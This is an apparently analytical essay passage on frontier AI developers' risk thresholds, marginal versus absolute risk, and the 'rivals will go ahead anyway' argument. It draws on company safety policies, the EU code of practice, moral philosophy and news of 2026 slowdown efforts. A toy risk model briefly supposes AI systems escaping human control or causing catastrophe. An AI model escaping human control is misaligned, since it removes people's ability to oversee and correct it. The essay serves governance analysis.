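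The safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on a risk limit. A company that signs the code must define how much systemic risk it will accept, leave a margin for error, and develop, sell or use a model only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must respond, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. The safeguards the code suggests include gradual access. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Because each company proposes its own limit, two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

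| Policy | Limit on risk | Net benefit | Comparison with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Yes, with required safeguards | Considered when choosing the safeguards | No general duty |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommended to the industry, promised only in part | Yes, explained in each Risk Report | Certain safeguards, but not other projects |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, 2025 | Yes, mostly through levels of capability or risk | Not enough by itself | Safeguards, but not other projects |
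| EU code, July 2025 | Yes, defined by each company | Not enough by itself | Safeguards, including gradual access, but not other projects |

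## Whether it matters that rivals will go ahead

In its policy of July 2026, Anthropic explains why it no longer promises to keep its models' risks within fixed limits whatever other companies do. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar point about governments, writing that a refusal to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The argument can be set out as follows:

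1. If this developer stops, its rivals will build similar models anyway.
2. Their models will be at least as dangerous as the one it would have built.
3. So stopping would not reduce the total risk, and might increase it.
4. An option that does not reduce the risk is not a safer alternative.
5. Therefore, the developer may go ahead.

The first premise is plausible if it means that rivals would catch up within months. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. But "anyway" implies that rivals would move just as fast without this developer, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it may speed up the whole industry. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example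 on safety, and that this leads other companies to race too.

Any developer can assert the second premise, but they can't all be the most careful. The least careful one can't use the argument, since a safer developer would take its place. The third premise is harder to judge because it depends on how the risks of several models combine.

The fourth premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because stopping is only one of the alternatives. A developer that can't make the world safer by closing down may still be able to vet its users or protect its weights better. Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million exchanges, and no rival forced it to. The argument is stronger against safeguards that make a company lose its lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost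 much of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June.

### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. *Marginal risk* is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon without AI, 5% with the best model already on sale and 6% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 5 percentage points compared with having no AI, but only 1 point compared with the best model already on sale.

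Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first a *pre-AI* baseline, which might mean the technology of 2023, and the second a *post-AI* baseline. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used. They worry that with post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If twenty more releases each added 1 point, the terrorists' chance of success would reach 26%, though no company had reported a marginal risk of more than 1 point. Measured against the pre-AI baseline, the last model would have a marginal risk of 25 points.

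Risk can grow even faster if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth. If each model could be 20% riskier than the last, the risk would grow about sixfold in ten releases. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But even a limit in percentage points is easy to get round if the baseline moves with each release. A model that adds 5 points would fail a limit of 2, but a company could add the same 5 points in three smaller releases that each pass.

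A post-AI baseline is still useful for some decisions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights adds little risk if the model only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. Withholding it would inconvenience its users and protect almost nobody. But even if one more such model makes little difference, the models already available may together be far too dangerous. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

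Including models that competitors have not yet built is riskier still. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### What companies' policies say about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation GovAI, looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explicitly or implicitly considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

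OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

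Google DeepMind said it might lower its security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security could do almost as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says the company's framework also lets it justify deploying a model by the model's marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta rated a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies each have a model that could guide the same attack, neither model's risk is critical, because the attackers could use the other one.

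Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably tell when it is safe to lower its safeguards. The company would have to assess a competitor's model, though companies struggle to assess their own, and judge protections that the competitor may keep secret. Bias could also lead it to overrate its own safeguards and underrate those of others. Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both models together. Lower safeguards would also lead to more accidental harm, such as from bad medical advice, because more people would use a risky model.

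Such clauses also let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Anthropic rewrote its own clause in 2026. In version 3.4, a "marginal risk analysis" is an argument that the risks of Anthropic's systems are relatively low in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company finds the industry's risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. Because the definition covers only unavoidable risks, any risks the companies could avoid by agreeing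 to slow down would not belong in the baseline.

Anthropic promises more if it is ahead. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic extent, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors' protections if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make an equally strong argument. A single careless competitor close behind would release it from both promises. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but the companies are so close together that its firmest promises may seldom apply.

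### What the third developer adds

Suppose several developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome. It has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of being safe and preventing anyone from building a dangerous one later.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Total risk | Risk added by the last developer |
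|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer can truthfully say it adds less than 3 points. But each of the three can call itself the third, because the other two would go ahead without it. Their marginal risks add up to only 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of the total that nobody has to answer for.

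Another way to measure the third developer's part is by the chance that its own system causes the catastrophe. If all three developers are equally likely to finish first, that chance is a third of 89.28%, or nearly 30%. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct. The earlier one measures how much the developer would reduce the risk if it alone left the race, while this one is closer to what it is responsible for if it stays. Someone it might kill has a serious complaint about a 30% chance of being killed by its system, even if a competitor's would otherwise have killed her.

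Some courts reason in a similar way about past harms. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company could say that he would have developed cancer even if it had protected him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable for failing to protect him.

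The third developer has a better defence if it is much more careful than the others. If its system had only a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 76%, which is 10 points lower than if it had stayed out, because it might finish before its more dangerous rivals. In this model, its presence reduces the total risk as long as its own system has less than about an 81% chance of causing a catastrophe. At 75%, the reduction would be about 2 points. But if the extra competition made the other two hurry, raising the risk from each of their systems from 90% to 95%, its presence would instead increase the total by about 1 point. So the argument from rivals can succeed, but only if the developer is clearly safer than its competitors and does not make them more dangerous.

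The third developer adds so little here because the other two have already made disaster very likely. If each system had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, three systems would carry a risk of 2.97%, and the third would add almost a full percentage point. So a developer that calls its added risk small because rivals pose the same danger is assuming either that disaster is already very likely or that the risks overlap, as they would if every company's models shared the same flaw.

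### When someone else could do less harm

Lazar's definition of necessity compares the options open to one defender. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers cases where somebody else could stop the same attack. Suppose X can stop it by inflicting ten or five units of harm on the attacker, and Y can stop it by inflicting four or three. On an *agent-centred* view, each defender must use his own least harmful option, so X may inflict five. On a *target-centred* view, the attacker should suffer no more than is necessary, whoever stops him, so X must leave the defence to Y.

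The paper defends the target-centred view with the example of a careful driver whose car goes out of control through a freak accident. A pedestrian in its path can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade, which would kill the driver. But someone else can, and will, press a button that bursts the tyres and only injures the driver. If the purpose of harming the driver is to save the pedestrian, not to punish the driver, there is no good reason to kill the driver.

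On this view, rivals' conduct can count against going ahead. A developer could not defend a risky model for medical research by showing that it had no safer model of its own if a competitor was about to offer the same benefit with less harm. But the comparison covers only options that provide the same benefit. If a rescuer could save either of two people, the paper's view would not require choosing the less harmful rescue, though Oberman's broader account might.

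What the person can know also matters. If the pedestrian has no idea whether anyone will press the button, the killing is unnecessary given the facts but permissible given his evidence. A developer may be equally unsure whether a competitor will provide a safer model, but it has months to find out, while the pedestrian has only seconds to decide.

In these cases the other person would do less harm. Developers usually cite rivals who could act more safely but won't.

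### Whether predicted wrongdoing removes an option

Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they could follow the best course of action but predictably won't. In a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less expert will write an adequate one.

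*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, think the professor ought to decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape a duty by being lazy. Actualists answer that if he accepted, as possibilists advise, the book would get no review. They can still criticise the professor, since they agree that he ought to accept and write the review.

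A developer faces the same problem if it doesn't trust itself to keep its restrictions. In the earlier four-option example, restricted release had a net benefit of 85 units and the narrow tool 48. Suppose managers expect to give in to customers and drop the restrictions, which would reduce the net benefit of release to 40. An actualist would tell them to offer the narrow tool, while a possibilist would tell them to choose restricted release and keep the restrictions.

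The dispute is about a person's own future choices, so it does little to settle the argument from rivals. A company doesn't control its rivals, so actualists and possibilists can both let it treat what they will do as a fact, just as the professor can count on somebody else to write a review if he declines. The dispute matters more for the question of what the whole industry should do. Developers as a group can't say that others will go ahead, at least if the group includes everyone who could. A possibilist would say that the group ought to slow down if it can, even if it won't. An actualist would reply that promises that only some companies kept could make things worse, for instance if only the careful ones slowed down. On either view, the group can choose to slow down only if its members can decide together and check on each other.

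### Slowing down together

In the three-developer example, stopping helps most when the others stop too. A developer that stops while both rivals continue reduces the total risk by 2.88 points. The reduction is 14.4 points if only one rival continues and 72 points if neither does.

Suppose each developer values going ahead about as much as cutting the total risk by 20 points. It will stop if both rivals stop, but continue if either continues. All three may then keep racing even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. A trustworthy promise from both rivals would be enough to make each one stop. But a developer that valued going ahead more than cutting the risk by 72 points would continue whatever the others did, and only enforcement could stop it.

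In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about this problem that had 1,171 signatories in one version. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that slowing down would become a real option, but they did not call for an immediate pause.

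Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These endorsements weaken the claim that rivals will go ahead whatever one company does, but they do not commit any company to slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

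The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. Amodei then published a second essay, which called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. According to the Japanese news site Mynavi News (2026), the assessments would also apply when a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. That would be early enough for the company to consider a different project, though a risk assessment alone wouldn't require it to. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could afford the costs.

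Anthropic's delay to training shows why promises are hard to rely on. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because its stock market filing also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to wait would need better evidence. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access similar to employees' could provide it.

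Cooperation among American companies may not be enough. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making them very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The United States would thus find out whether China was willing to stop before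 treating China's refusal as a reason to continue.
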